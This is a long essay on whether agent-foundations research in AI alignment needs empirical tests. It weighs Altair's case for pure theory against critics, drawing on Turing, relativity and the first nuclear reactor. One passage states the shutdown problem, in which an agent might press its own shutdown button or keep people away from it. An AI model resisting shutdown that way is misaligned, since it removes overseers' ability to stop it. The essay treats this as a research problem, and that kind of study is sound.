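# Empirical feedback loops as a test for foundational alignment theory

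## Theories of agency and what it means to test them

Foundational alignment theory is the attempt to define agents, goals and concepts mathematically, so that people who build powerful AI systems can know what those systems will do. In this literature, an agent is roughly anything that has a model of the world and acts to bring about certain outcomes. People and chess programs are agents in this sense, and companies may be too. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what people want from it. Researchers in the oldest branch of the theory, agent foundations, try to develop a mathematical account of agency, mostly through definitions and proofs. Researchers in other branches start from learning and study how a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training) develops its concepts and internal structure.

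In *My research agenda in agent foundations* (2023), Alex Altair compares the theory of agency he hopes for to two earlier advances. Newton's *Principia* let people answer questions about the motion of bodies. The Church–Turing thesis, which equates what a fixed procedure can compute with what a simple abstract machine can compute, let them answer questions about the powers and limits of computers. Nobody yet has a comparable theory of agents, and researchers disagree about how to get one, in particular about whether they can make progress without predictions they can test on real systems.

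### Why anyone wants a general account

A general account of agents would hold for systems more capable than any that existed when it was written. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, argued that such an account is needed. They begin with an experiment by two researchers, Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm (a search by random variation and selection) to design an oscillating circuit. The resulting design used the tracks of the circuit board as a radio, which picked up oscillations from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the features that seemed relevant could not have produced that solution. If a simple search can exploit what its designers left out, a system cleverer than its designers can do so on a larger scale, and good behaviour in tests is then weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

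Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted designers to understand exactly what problem a system is meant to solve and why that particular system should solve it. The second question had to wait until the systems existed, but they thought work on the first could begin at once, and they used chess as an example. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of all possible continuations. No computer could search the whole tree, but engineers now had a definition of ideal play to approximate.

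In *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022), John Wentworth argues that a rough proxy for what one wants tends to fail once something optimises hard against it. Suppose engineers fear that a secure device leaks its internal signals by radio, so they design it to make the leaked signal have zero correlation with the internal one. An adversary may still recover the secret. If the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance and the leaked signal is its square, the correlation is zero, yet a listener who picks up a 0 knows the internal signal at once. Zero mutual information is a stronger condition, under which the leaked signal carries no information about the internal one, so even a cleverer listener learns nothing from it. Wentworth wants definitions of goals, optimisation and abstraction that withstand optimisation as mutual information does.

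Such definitions are hard to find because real agents are part of the world they act on. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant illustrate this in *Embedded Agency* (2019) with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He is outside the game, can hold all of it in his head, and affects it only through the controller. The standard mathematics fits Alexei well. Its best-known model, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, weighs every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward, though no computer could run it. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and her own decisions are among the facts about it. Demski and Garrabrant divide her difficulties into four overlapping problems: how she can choose at all, how she can model a world too big to fit in her head, how she can trust a successor more intelligent than herself, and how she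 can keep her own parts from pursuing goals of their own.

There may be no tidy theory of Emmy. In *We are confused about agency* (2026), Cole Wyeth, who works in agent foundations, accepts that expected utility maximisation (choosing the action whose outcomes score best on average, weighted by probability) works well for ideal agents, but he expects no equally clean theory for agents with limited computing power. Agency may be more like life, which has a few common principles, such as natural selection, and many separate mechanisms. One reader objected that a theory of limited agents should turn into the theory of ideal agents as the limits recede. Wyeth answered that any clean theory would have to meet this condition, but that the condition gives no reason to think such a theory exists, which seems right.

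### How the work began and spread

The field began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers produced both the 2014 agenda and *Embedded Agency*. MIRI has since given up the work, announcing in June 2024 that its Agent Foundations team would leave at the end of the month and continue independently (MIRI, 2024). Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results in the time available. In the announcement, MIRI praised the team's work and did not call its theorems wrong or its questions pointless.

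By then others had taken the work in several directions. Wentworth's programme rests on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that the world has low-dimensional summaries that very different minds will all come to use. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly statement of strategy, treats the lack of understanding of such summaries as the main obstacle to most other approaches. Timaeus, a research organisation, applies singular learning theory (SLT), Sumio Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning, to neural networks. The UK AI Security Institute's description of its Alignment Project includes a call for work on the phases of training, which lists quantities from SLT as candidates to track. The *Agent Foundations* index on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this work appears, also lists Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, fellowships at Altair's group Dovetail, workshops at Carnegie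 Mellon University for 2025 and 2026, and a new organisation, AIXI Labs, from July 2026. These groups differ considerably in how soon they expect to test their mathematics against measurements.

### The four links of a feedback loop

A feedback loop is a cycle with four links: a theory yields a prediction, someone measures the thing predicted, the measurement leads to a verdict on the theory, and the verdict leads to a revision of it. A pendulum can illustrate all four links, and *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) uses a pendulum to explain why physics needed a theory of heat.

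A weight swings through a small angle on a string of length *L*. If gravity and the pull of the string are the only forces on it, mechanics implies that one full swing takes 2π√(*L*/*g*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre string, this is about two seconds. Mechanics also implies that the energy of the swing stays constant, so a pendulum that starts with a swing of ten centimetres should keep that swing for ever. An observer with a clock and a ruler finds that a full swing does take about two seconds, but that the swing shrinks until the weight hangs still. Something in the account is therefore wrong, and physicists revise it by adding friction, which transfers the energy of the swing to the microscopic motion of the surroundings. That energy is heat, and physicists needed a further theory to explain it.

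A theory that implies nothing measurable gives researchers no prediction to test. Theorems about AIXI have this problem because no one can build AIXI. To get a prediction about a real program, a researcher must add an argument about how a program that needs less computation would resemble AIXI. If the prediction fails, the error may be in that argument rather than in the theorems.

Sometimes a theory makes a definite prediction, but the instrument isn't good enough to test it. An observer whose ruler had marks only every five centimetres might watch the pendulum for some time and see no loss. In neural networks, the interesting quantities, such as how complex a network's solution is or whether it has anything like a goal, can't be measured directly. Researchers have to estimate them, and an estimate can be wrong even when the theory is right, or match the prediction for unrelated reasons.

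A good measurement can still fail to test a theory if nobody said beforehand which result would count against it, or if rival theories imply the same number. The two-second swing is an example of the second problem. Light friction hardly changes the timing, so an observer who timed the pendulum but never looked at the width of the swing would have confirmed the frictionless theory and its rival equally well.

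Last, everyone may agree that a prediction failed and still leave the theory unchanged. A physicist could dismiss the pendulum as a bad specimen. A subtler failure is to revise the theory in a way that accounts for the one awkward result and implies nothing else. Adding friction was a better revision because it implies that a pendulum will swing for longer in a jar with the air pumped out, which anyone with a pump can check. Researchers may also drop the subject, as when MIRI's 2024 decision changed what people worked on but did not change the theory.

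### What a theory can be checked against

The easiest way to test a theory of agency is to check it against its own proofs. *Embedded Agency* contains a good example, the five-and-ten problem. An agent that wants money must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. It knows its own program, and it decides by searching for a proof that the five pays more, taking the ten if it finds none. Surprisingly, given enough time to search, it takes the five. Löb's theorem, a result in logic about statements that concern their own provability, guarantees that the agent can prove "if I take the five I get five, and if I take the ten I get nothing". The agent acts on this proof and never takes the ten, so the statement about the ten is true simply because its condition is false. This shows, without an experiment, that a natural-looking definition of choice is defective.

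Toy models are systems small enough to analyse exactly, which researchers build to show one phenomenon. Soares and Fallenstein describe one called the shutdown problem. The task is to find preferences under which an agent shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no reason to press the button itself or to keep others away from it. Soares and Fallenstein knew only of partial solutions, and said they hoped insight from small cases would apply to large ones. The toy model alone cannot show that the insight will carry over, because its builder chose what to leave out.

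Trained networks differ in that nobody designed them to illustrate the theory. There are many of them, and researchers can inspect their internals, retrain them and measure them repeatedly. But the mathematics fits them less closely. SLT, for instance, describes an idealised Bayesian learner, whereas engineers train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters a little at a time to reduce error. Hoogland acknowledges this gap.

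Finally, a theory can be tested on highly capable agents, the ones it is for. The result would bear most directly on the claim that matters, but it is the hardest to get safely. *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025) cites the danger of such experiments as part of a defence of working without them. Researchers who say that a theory "passed a test" may mean any of these four, and a theory can do very well on its own proofs and toy models while nobody knows how it does on the rest.

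### Predictions, later fits and the reach of a theorem

A correct prediction of something nobody had yet observed counts for more than an explanation that someone fitted afterwards. The reason is arithmetical. A polynomial with *n* adjustable coefficients will pass exactly through any *n* points, provided no two lie on the same vertical line, so the fact that it passes through them is no evidence that a polynomial produced them. Put in terms of probability, a result favours a theory over a rival to the extent of the ratio

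P(result | theory) / P(result | rival).

A theory that can accommodate every result gains little support from any of them, because it gives each one a low probability. Nate Showell, replying to Altair, makes this criticism of agent foundations, saying that its theorists use humans and existing AI systems mainly as targets to "overfit" their models to. Altair rejects this description and says the aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems, though no such theory is ready.

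The date of a prediction matters less than how much freedom the theorist had to make it fit the result. A formula with nothing left to adjust passes a real test when it matches an old measurement, while a forecast so vague that most outcomes would satisfy it tests very little, however early it comes. An intermediate case from the same discussion is Wyeth's earlier prediction that large language models would, without extra training, do reasonably well at forecasting sequences from the universal distribution. This is Ray Solomonoff's scheme, in which sequences that simple programs can generate are more probable. The models apparently do forecast them reasonably well. The prediction came before the result, which counts in its favor, but "reasonably well" sets no threshold, and Wyeth calls the tie to theory very loose. It is hard to say which theorem a poor result would have counted against.

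A theorem has the form "if these conditions hold, this follows", and no measurement can refute one that has been correctly proved. A measurement can refute the further claim that some real system meets the conditions. When the pendulum stopped, it showed that this pendulum had friction, but it didn't refute the mathematics of frictionless pendulums. Similarly, zero mutual information between two signals guarantees that neither reveals anything about the other, but the secure device could still leak information through its power supply, as Bird and Layzell's oscillator might lead one to suspect.

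Wentworth gives an example from economics in the interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022). Coherence theorems appear to show that a system must be maximising expected utility if nobody can extract money from it through a clever series of trades. An ideal financial market is such a system, so Wentworth went looking for its utility function. Economists had already proved that in general there isn't one. A market's behaviour depends on how wealth is spread among its traders, and trading changes that spread, so the market as a whole need not act like a single trader with fixed preferences. The theorems are still valid, but they apply less widely than they seemed to. Mathematics was enough to find this limit because an ideal market is itself a mathematical object, whereas a trained network has to be studied empirically. Wentworth's "acid test" for a definition requires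 both proof and evidence from real systems that whatever satisfies the definition also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

### A strong question and a weak one

In its strong form, the demand for feedback loops is better put as a claim about applicability than about progress: no theory of agency will come to describe real agents reliably unless measurements correct it along the way. The claim that foundational theory makes no progress without tests is too strong, since the five-and-ten problem is progress of a kind and needed no test. An anonymous critic of Altair comes close to this broader claim, writing that approaches which ignore experiment "almost universally fail". The critic can reply that the five-and-ten problem is progress in mathematics, and that nobody has shown it to matter for any machine. One clear case of a theory that came to describe its subject accurately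 through thought alone would count heavily against the claim about applicability. Altair proposes Turing's theory of computation, and the critic answers that people still needed experience to learn where that theory matters in practice.

The weak form is that tests make progress faster and more reliable. It allows for long stretches of pure theory, and how much to test depends on whether the tests are worth the time and effort. A reader of Altair's 2023 agenda asked "what are your feedback loops?" and wondered whether the field could do better than waiting a few years to learn if an idea was any good. Altair expected even incremental results to take years, and preferred to look for "sources of feedback" in general rather than experiments in particular. Another reader worried that pressure for quick feedback would push researchers towards whatever is easy to check. Both worries are reasonable,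 and which matters more depends partly on how much time there is. For anyone who shares MIRI's view that there is little, the weak form is in practice nearly as strong a reason to test as the strong form, because a theory that took decades to get right without tests would come too late to use.

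## The case for theory before experiment

In August 2025, two years after a reader asked about his feedback loops, Altair gave a fuller answer in a post. He places agent foundations somewhere between mathematics and science because it studies something in the real world using almost entirely mathematical methods. He spends his time reading mathematics books, pacing and trying to prove theorems, and he says he has never thought that he needed to run an experiment next. Being asked for one strikes him much like being asked to solder a prototype.

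His argument rests on the premises that agency doesn't depend on what an agent consists of, that researchers have already seen enough agents, and that they lack understanding rather than data. The anonymous critic, who does not work on AI safety, disputes all three premises at length. Other readers responded to particular points.

### Altair's premises and the objections to them

A program computes the same function on silicon as on paper, so a theorem about the program holds for both, and nobody has to examine the silicon. Altair thinks agency is also independent of its substrate, though he and his colleagues are not yet sure which substrate-independent thing it is and are still looking for the right mathematical objects. The critic objects that for every model that captures a complicated system, a great many similar-looking ones don't, and in the critic's view only observation can separate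 them. Substrate independence doesn't remove the need for observation. The same equations may describe the spread of both measles and a rumour, but somebody has to count cases to find out whether they do. The critic also suspects that a theory meant to cover every architecture and training method will fit none of them well, and quotes Nate Soares's expectation that the first powerful artificial minds will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no separate goal inside.

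Altair argues that chemists needed experiments because everyday experience fits many theories of matter, but that agency is different. He has lived among agents for decades, and he believes that what he knows already contains the answers to his questions, as axioms contain the truth of a conjecture. He grants that a theorist needs some relevant experience first. He thinks Archimedes could not have discovered the theory of computation, despite being able to watch people calculate, but that Charles Babbage's contemporaries could have. The example also gives a reason to doubt his argument, because Archimedes would not have noticed that he lacked anything, and a theorist today has no obvious way to tell whether his own position is more like that of Archimedes or of Babbage.

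The critic points out that existing observations don't settle how far the systems people want to align are agents at all. People behave like agents in some ways and not in others, and the critic thinks that sorting these out may be the most important thing a theory of agency could do. Humans are available for study, and current AI models are easy to query repeatedly. Altair anticipates this objection and replies that current models don't display the phenomenon he wants to understand, since powerful agents do not yet exist. This reply fits poorly with his claim about experience, because people aren't powerful agents in his sense either. If watching people teaches a theorist about such agents, measuring a language model might do so too. Otherwise, his decades among people have taught him less about powerful agents than he supposes.

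Altair says that most scientists see a phenomenon and look for its laws, while AI researchers already know the laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the starting conditions of learning algorithms. They want to know which phenomena will follow, such as how many systems will show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources. On this view, more observation would help researchers understand these phenomena about as much as more examples of prime numbers help someone prove a theorem about primes.

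Mateusz Bagiński, replying to Altair, accepts that theoretical work alone might be enough, but doubts that anyone can know this in advance. Agency may resemble computation, or it may resemble the complex systems about which researchers can prove a few things but must otherwise rely on simulation or observation. A person can know the laws that govern a system and still be unable to reason out their consequences. A reader of *The Plan* gives the example of methanol, which freezes at −98 °C. Nobody can explain by intuitive argument why the figure isn't −96, although a molecular simulation will produce it.

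Theorists can also learn from observation what needs explaining. Bagiński's example is Kleiber's law, under which an animal's metabolic rate grows roughly as the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal ten thousand times heavier uses about a thousand times the energy. A simple argument based on heat loss through the body's surface predicts a power of two-thirds. Max Kleiber's measurements in the 1930s were closer to three-quarters, which left a discrepancy to explain. In 1997 Geoffrey West and colleagues derived the three-quarters figure from the geometry of the networks that carry blood and other supplies.

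The critic relied on an old remark by the AI researcher Richard Ngo that people go wrong when they reason about intelligence by analogy with physics. Ngo answered that he has changed his position dramatically and would now treat even sociology much more like physics. Nobody in the exchange offers a way to settle which science the study of agency will resemble, other than trying to build the theory.

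Altair also clarified that he does not ignore reality. He uses "experiments" to mean things like training networks, not all contact with the world, and "what I'm doing" to mean only his present work. When he formulates conjectures, he is "constantly fretting about whether various assumptions match reality well enough". Once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will work out concrete ways to apply it. He has been looking for such a theory for a little over three years and would not be surprised to need a few more.

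This makes much of the dispute about timing, and he has a fair point there, since no one can test a conjecture that hasn't been stated. But he doesn't say how strong a claim must be before it should be tested. And when he worries about his assumptions, he compares them with his own idea of reality, which may itself be wrong.

A reply on LessWrong, *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, defends thought experiments as the field's form of experiment. They are quick, need few resources, and can be run on abstract structures that don't exist in any laboratory. How well they work depends on how well experience has trained the person running them. The post also argues that a superintelligent system would leave no chance to learn from failure, and calls getting a complicated new technology right on the first attempt "almost unprecedented", though Altair thinks history offers some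 encouraging precedents.

### Turing and the theory of computation

Altair's main example is Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. He wrote that Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers, and doubted that experiments had helped with the paper. He seems right about the experiments but wrong about the motive. One commenter questioned the motive, and another recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing was attacking a problem in pure mathematics. Altair said he had not been confident of the claim and was happy to have it flagged. Turing was working on David Hilbert's decision problem, which is to find a procedure that determines whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. To prove that no such procedure exists, he had to define exactly what a procedure is.

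Turing based his answer on ordinary observations about human "computers", as people who did calculations were called in 1936. He imagined one working on squared paper, able to take in only a few squares at a time and to be in only finitely many states of mind. He discarded every other detail, and the result was the Turing machine. Mathematicians soon proved that Alonzo Church's lambda calculus and Kurt Gödel's recursive functions, which look quite different, define exactly the same computable functions as Turing machines. The physical test came later, after the first electronic stored-program computer ran in Manchester in 1948. No machine built since has computed a function that a Turing machine can't.

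Turing's definition of computation is Altair's best case. Turing started from observations anyone could have made and reasoned out the rest, and later tests did not change his definition. But he had an advantage that theorists of agency lack, because Hilbert had posed a precise question and a proof would show that Turing had answered it. No comparable question about agents exists, and definitions of agency have not turned out to be equivalent. The critic suspects that computation was unique in how neatly it could be formalised.

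The argument also depends on which part of the theory of computation one has in mind. *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* separates four levels. The top level is what a Turing machine can compute at all. The second is complexity classes, which sort problems by the resources they need. The third is what is tractable in our universe, which the Cobham–Edmonds thesis equates with problems solvable in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size). The bottom level is what chips and neurons do. Proof is enough for the top two levels, but the lower two also depend on facts about the world. For example, an algorithm that takes 10¹⁰⁰ × *n* steps on an input of size *n* runs in polynomial time but is too slow to ever finish. The critic makes the same complaint about results whose constants are too large to be practical.

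Even the top level may contain an empirical claim. The same post quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who asks whether the Church–Turing thesis is about what physical devices can compute, the meaning of the word "computable", or a little of both. A theory of agency could perhaps be as secure as the upper levels. But people want the theory so that they can make particular machines safe, which requires it to apply at the lower levels too.

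### Quantum computing, relativity and cosmology

Theorists also worked out much of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. David Deutsch described a universal one in 1985, and in 1994 Peter Shor found a fast way for such a machine to factor large numbers. They derived these results from quantum mechanics, which physicists had been testing for more than half a century, for example on the light that atoms emit. Altair describes his own task as deriving phenomena from known laws, so this is in some ways a closer parallel than Turing. But it supports his case only if such derivations are feasible in the study of agents, as they were for Shor's algorithm. Deriving the freezing point of methanol by intuitive argument, for example, is not feasible.

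Quantum error correction works if errors in a machine's parts are rare enough and not too strongly linked. Proofs could not establish whether real devices meet this condition, so engineers later had to test it on hardware. In 2024, a team at Google reported a chip on which errors in the protected information became rarer as the team used more parts to protect it.

Bagiński mentions Einstein as another possible precedent, and the commenter aysja includes Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity in a long list of foundational ideas that came from thinking. The list also includes Rolf Landauer's lower limit on the energy needed to erase one bit of information, which he derived in 1961 and physicists first tested directly in 2012. The critic replies that such theories reached their final form because scientists later studied experiments closely.

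Experiments came before Einstein's theory as well as after it. By 1905 he had Maxwell's equations, measurements of the speed of light in moving water, and several failed attempts to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), he also suggested that further study of radioactive elements might prove *E* = *mc*². More than thirty years later, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the equation to explain that the mass lost when a uranium atom splits becomes energy, about 200 million electron volts per atom. Laboratories soon confirmed that uranium was splitting as they had said.

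Measurement played a larger part in general relativity. Astronomers had known in outline since 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns more than Newton's theory can explain, by about 43 arcseconds a century. In 1913 Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that Einstein's draft theory of gravity accounted for only 18. He kept the draft for two more years, but listed this failure among his reasons for abandoning it in 1915. The theory that replaced it gave 43 with no adjustable parameters. General relativity therefore went through prediction, measurement, verdict and revision before Einstein finished it, using data that other people had collected for other reasons. Photographs of an eclipse in 1919 then supported its prediction that starlight passing the Sun would bend by twice as much as a Newtonian calculation implied.

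Altair points out that cosmologists have built a very precise theory of the universe's origin although they can't intervene in it. But they have measured the universe continually. Einstein's 1917 model described a static universe, and he added a term to his equations to keep it static. Edwin Hubble showed in 1929 that more distant galaxies recede faster, and Einstein gave up the static model. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted that the hot early universe had left behind radiation at about five degrees above absolute zero. Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson reported radiation at about three and a half degrees in 1965, which badly damaged the rival steady-state theory. In 1998 observations of exploding stars showed that the expansion is speeding up, which few cosmologists had expected.

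Cosmology therefore shows only that a science can do without interventions, since it still relies on measurements. Altair might accept this, given his clarification. Agent foundations would then need a counterpart to astronomers' observations that is more systematic than a researcher's memory of the people he has met.

### The first nuclear reactor

Altair's most striking precedent is that nuclear physicists got the first nuclear reactions and detonations "(mostly) right on the first try". Chicago Pile-1, a stack of graphite blocks and uranium in a squash court, worked the first time anyone ran it, on 2 December 1942. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Atoms forge a Scientific Revolution* counts it as the 31st experimental pile. *Piles of Piles*, a survey of wartime work, reports that six countries built about ninety piles between early 1939 and late 1946, including simple graphite columns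 and full production reactors.

Physicists had needed experiments even to find out what they were dealing with. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons in 1934 and thought he had made new elements heavier than uranium. He had split the atom, but nobody realised it for about five years. The clue came in 1938, when Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element much too light to fit the accepted explanation, in the residue of a similar experiment. By April 1939, two groups at Columbia University had published measurements showing that a splitting uranium atom releases more neutrons, which might split other atoms.

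Whether a chain reaction would keep going depended on the reproduction factor *k*, the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. The reaction can grow if *k* is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. Impurities absorb neutrons, and nobody knew whether any practical arrangement would get *k* above 1. From July 1941 researchers measured *k* by building piles too small to sustain a reaction, and a year later they had enough results to choose a design.

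*Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the measurements continued during construction. Small piles had given a *k* of 1.039 for the arrangement of uranium oxide that would fill most of the structure, and 1.067 for the uranium metal. Every night the team left indium foil near the centre of the big pile, and in the morning they measured how radioactive the neutrons had made it. If *k* were exactly 1, this activity *A* would grow as the square of the pile's effective radius *R*, so *R*²/*A* would stay constant. With *k* above 1, the ratio should fall, reaching zero at the size where the reaction sustains itself. It was 390 at the 15th layer, 149 at the 36th, 25 at the 51st and 9.5 at the 54th. Extending the curve gave zero at about the 56th layer, and the team stopped at the 57th.

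With every control strip out, the finished pile had an effective reproduction factor of about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly once a minute. Fermi then compared the size at which the pile had become critical with the size the earlier measurements implied, and concluded that the small piles had given a value of *k* that was 0.003 or 0.004 too low. The team had been confident the pile would work, largely because of the thirty piles before it. Norman Hilberry, who stood by with an axe to release an emergency control rod, later told colleagues he had felt silly, because they all knew the scientific work would be all right.

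Altair's description is thus true of the final assembly but misleading about the work that led up to it. Theory was still indispensable because it identified a number that physicists could measure safely in small piles and use to predict how a large one would behave. Without theory, they would have had to enlarge their piles until one had a runaway reaction.

The record on detonations is more mixed. Los Alamos gave up a gun-type plutonium bomb in 1944, after measurements showed that plutonium from reactors splits spontaneously too often for the design to work. In 1954 the hydrogen bomb test Castle Bravo released about 15 megatons instead of the predicted 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

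### Wentworth's argument that theory narrows the search

Wentworth argues that trial and error works well only where theory has cut down the number of things to try. This argument does not depend on anyone already having enough data. His essay *Everyday lessons from high dimensional optimization* gives the arithmetic. A design with *n* features and *k* options for each has *kⁿ* versions. Even with two options apiece, a bridge with a hundred thousand features has more versions than the universe has electrons, so guessing at random is hopeless. A less crude method is to make random changes and keep those that help, which is roughly how the bacterium *E. coli* finds food. That works in a puddle, which has three dimensions. But on a slope in *n* dimensions, only one of *n* perpendicular directions leads downhill, so with a thousand dimensions about 99.9 per cent of the effort is wasted. An engineer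 who can work out which strut of a bridge fails first avoids this waste by changing only that strut.

Readers of the essay pointed out that a searcher who changes every feature slightly at once has an efficiency of about 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*. Wentworth agreed with the mathematics but replied that it seldom applies, because a new bridge costs about the same to test however little it differs from the last. Another reader pointed out that computers find good chip designs by semi-random search. Wentworth replied that this needs a cheap, accurate simulator and a correct definition of success, both of which people have to supply by understanding the problem.

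Modern AI is a partial counterexample to Wentworth's argument. Engineers search through billions of parameters with little theory of what they will find. They can do this because they have a score to improve, such as accuracy in predicting text, and an algorithm called backpropagation calculates which small changes to the parameters would improve it, using about as much computation as running the network. Nobody has a score for whether a system's goals are the right ones, so the argument is stronger for alignment than for AI in general.

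The 2023 version of *The Plan* applies the argument to engineering. If engineers in 1600 had wanted a mile-high tower as soon as possible, they would have done better to test materials and study how structures carry loads, and build the tower only near the end, than to build ever taller towers. The physicists in Chicago did much the same with their small piles. Both examples favour developing theory alongside constant measurement of the parts. Wentworth accepts that such measurement is useful, but mainly warns that researchers in a field without good theory are usually not measuring what they think they are, in which case repeated testing corrects very little.

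One of Wentworth's own tests took little effort and was informative. Theorists often propose to find the agent in a system by looking for a part that matches a standard mathematical model of an agent. Wentworth tried a very simplified version of this on equations that biologists had developed to describe how *E. coli* follows chemical signals. He reports in *The Plan* that the calculation was extremely unstable, because the definition was too loose to pick out one answer. He concluded that it omitted constraints people rely on, without noticing, when they recognise an agent. The experiment bore directly on what a definition of agency must contain, although Altair finds it hard to think how an experiment could bear on his own work.

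A theory can also narrow the search to the wrong place. A reader of the 2025 version of *The Plan* accuses Wentworth of leaping from a few examples to a general theory instead of generalising slowly from many, the fault Francis Bacon found in Aristotle's followers. Wentworth's own tower example mentions a mistake of this sort, Galileo's miscalculation of the strength of a beam. Galileo's result was about three times the strength that elastic theory now gives, and engineers who trusted it would have considered tower designs that would collapse. Later in the seventeenth century, Edme Mariotte found the discrepancy by loading rods of wood and glass until they broke.

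## The charge that untested theory drifts

Galileo's mistake about beams lasted about forty years, until Mariotte tested the theory by breaking rods. Critics of agent foundations fear that its theorists could make a similar mistake and never find out, because nobody in the field runs comparable experiments. The danger is that a theory drifts away from the systems it is meant to describe without anything revealing the error.

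### Why proof can't pick the right model

The anonymous critic who answered Altair makes the argument at greatest length. The critic starts from Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that a precisely stated problem has a million times more wrong answers than right ones, and extends it to models. Each model that captures a complicated system has a vast number of lookalikes that are just as elegant but miss what matters. Mathematicians can't separate them by proof, because they can prove theorems about a bad model as rigorously as about a good one. Somebody has to compare the models with the system, and theorists who never do so have "precisely zero means" of discovering that they chose wrongly.

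Johannes Kepler produced models of both sorts. In 1596 he proposed that the spheres of the six known planets fit around and inside the five regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron. Only five such solids exist, so the scheme explained why there were six planets, and it gave their distances roughly right. Some years later he tried to fit a circular orbit to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars and found a discrepancy of eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He trusted the observations, gave up circles and eventually arrived at the ellipse. The geometry of the solids is as sound as that of ellipses, and he remained fond of the solids all his life.

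A rough calculation shows how much the number of rivals matters. Suppose that exactly one of a million equally attractive models is right, and that the right model passes every test while a wrong one passes any given test one time in ten. One test leaves about 100,000 wrong models, and six independent tests leave about one. Theorems about a favourite model rule out none of its rivals, and rule out the favourite only if they expose an absurd consequence, as in the five-and-ten problem.

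Altair could answer that his decades among agents amount to many such tests. But a test rules out rival theories only if they could have failed it. If theorists build their models to fit what they remember of people, all of those models will pass.

Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI safety company Conjecture, worries more about the people doing the reasoning than about the number of models. The critic quotes him as saying that people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. If each step in an argument has a 95 per cent chance of being right, a chain of twenty steps has about a 36 per cent chance. Mathematicians can check each step of a proof, nowadays by computer. But Leahy was talking about philosophy, and agent foundations contains a good deal of it. Nobody can check by computer that a definition of "goal" captures what people mean by the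 word, or that it will fit a machine.

The critic also accuses theorists of "streetlighting", which means studying what is easy to study rather than what is likely to solve the problem. People in AI safety usually make this charge against researchers who run easy experiments on current models. The critic thinks it applies equally to those who prove theorems about toy models, because they have left out the awkward details that would show whether they were on the right track. The critic also thinks the rigour of the proofs makes the conclusions look better supported than they are.

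### The record of thinking first

Critics of pure theory argue that the long list of successes its defenders can cite, from relativity to the Turing machine, is a product of selection. Eugene Wigner's essay on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in science covers the mathematics that turned out to be useful and leaves out the much larger amount that never did. The true laws of physics are short and elegant, but so are infinitely many false ones, so a theory's elegance doesn't show that it is true.

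The commenter aysja answered that experiments have a selection effect too, since most also lead nowhere, yet nobody concludes that experiment is hopeless. Base rates also don't measure how much the rare successes are worth. An approach that succeeds one time in a hundred and yields 1,000 units of value when it succeeds averages 10 units per attempt, twice as much as one that succeeds half the time and yields 10. In aysja's view, concepts from philosophical and mathematical thought account for a very large share of scientific progress, and researchers should in any case choose a method to suit the problem.

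The critic was not persuaded, arguing that the method has worked when an experiment rules out an idea, and that a theorist who never tests an idea has no comparable way to reject it. The critic also objected that aysja had conflated philosophy with mathematics. Most of the examples were thought experiments, which the critic considers useful.

I think aysja is right that a low success rate is no reason to abandon a search when a success would be valuable enough. But this holds only if people can recognise a success when they have one. Turing's contemporaries could check that he had answered Hilbert's question, and physicists could eventually check Einstein's work. If someone has a hundred definitions of agency and one of them is excellent, it is of little use without some way to find out which one it is.

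### The comparison with string theory

Nate Showell, another of Altair's readers, compares agent foundations to string theory. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder has long criticised string theorists for working where experiments can't reach, and Showell thinks both fields do so by choosing subjects that can't be tested. String theorists study the very early universe and the Planck scale, the minute distances at which gravity and quantum mechanics should both matter. Agent foundations researchers, Showell says, study idealised superintelligent systems. Early computer scientists could expect to have computers one day, but Showell sees no similar prospect of experiments, or even of rigorous observation, for agent foundations.

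Altair called this a misconception, because he wants to understand agency in general. Showell replied that the complaint was about method, not aim, and asked to see any testable predictions about present systems. Showell had come to doubt that idealised models were relevant because of the "persistent failure" to connect them to real ones. Altair did not offer a prediction, but said that reasoning about idealised superintelligence was neither his own method nor most of what Garrabrant, Demski, Ngo or Wentworth do.

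Besides his own forecast about language models and the universal distribution, Cole Wyeth mentioned work by Peter Bloem that apparently shows the converse, that training a model first on data resembling Solomonoff's makes it better at predicting ordinary text. Wyeth had not yet looked into this work, but it attempts the kind of bridge that Showell said was missing.

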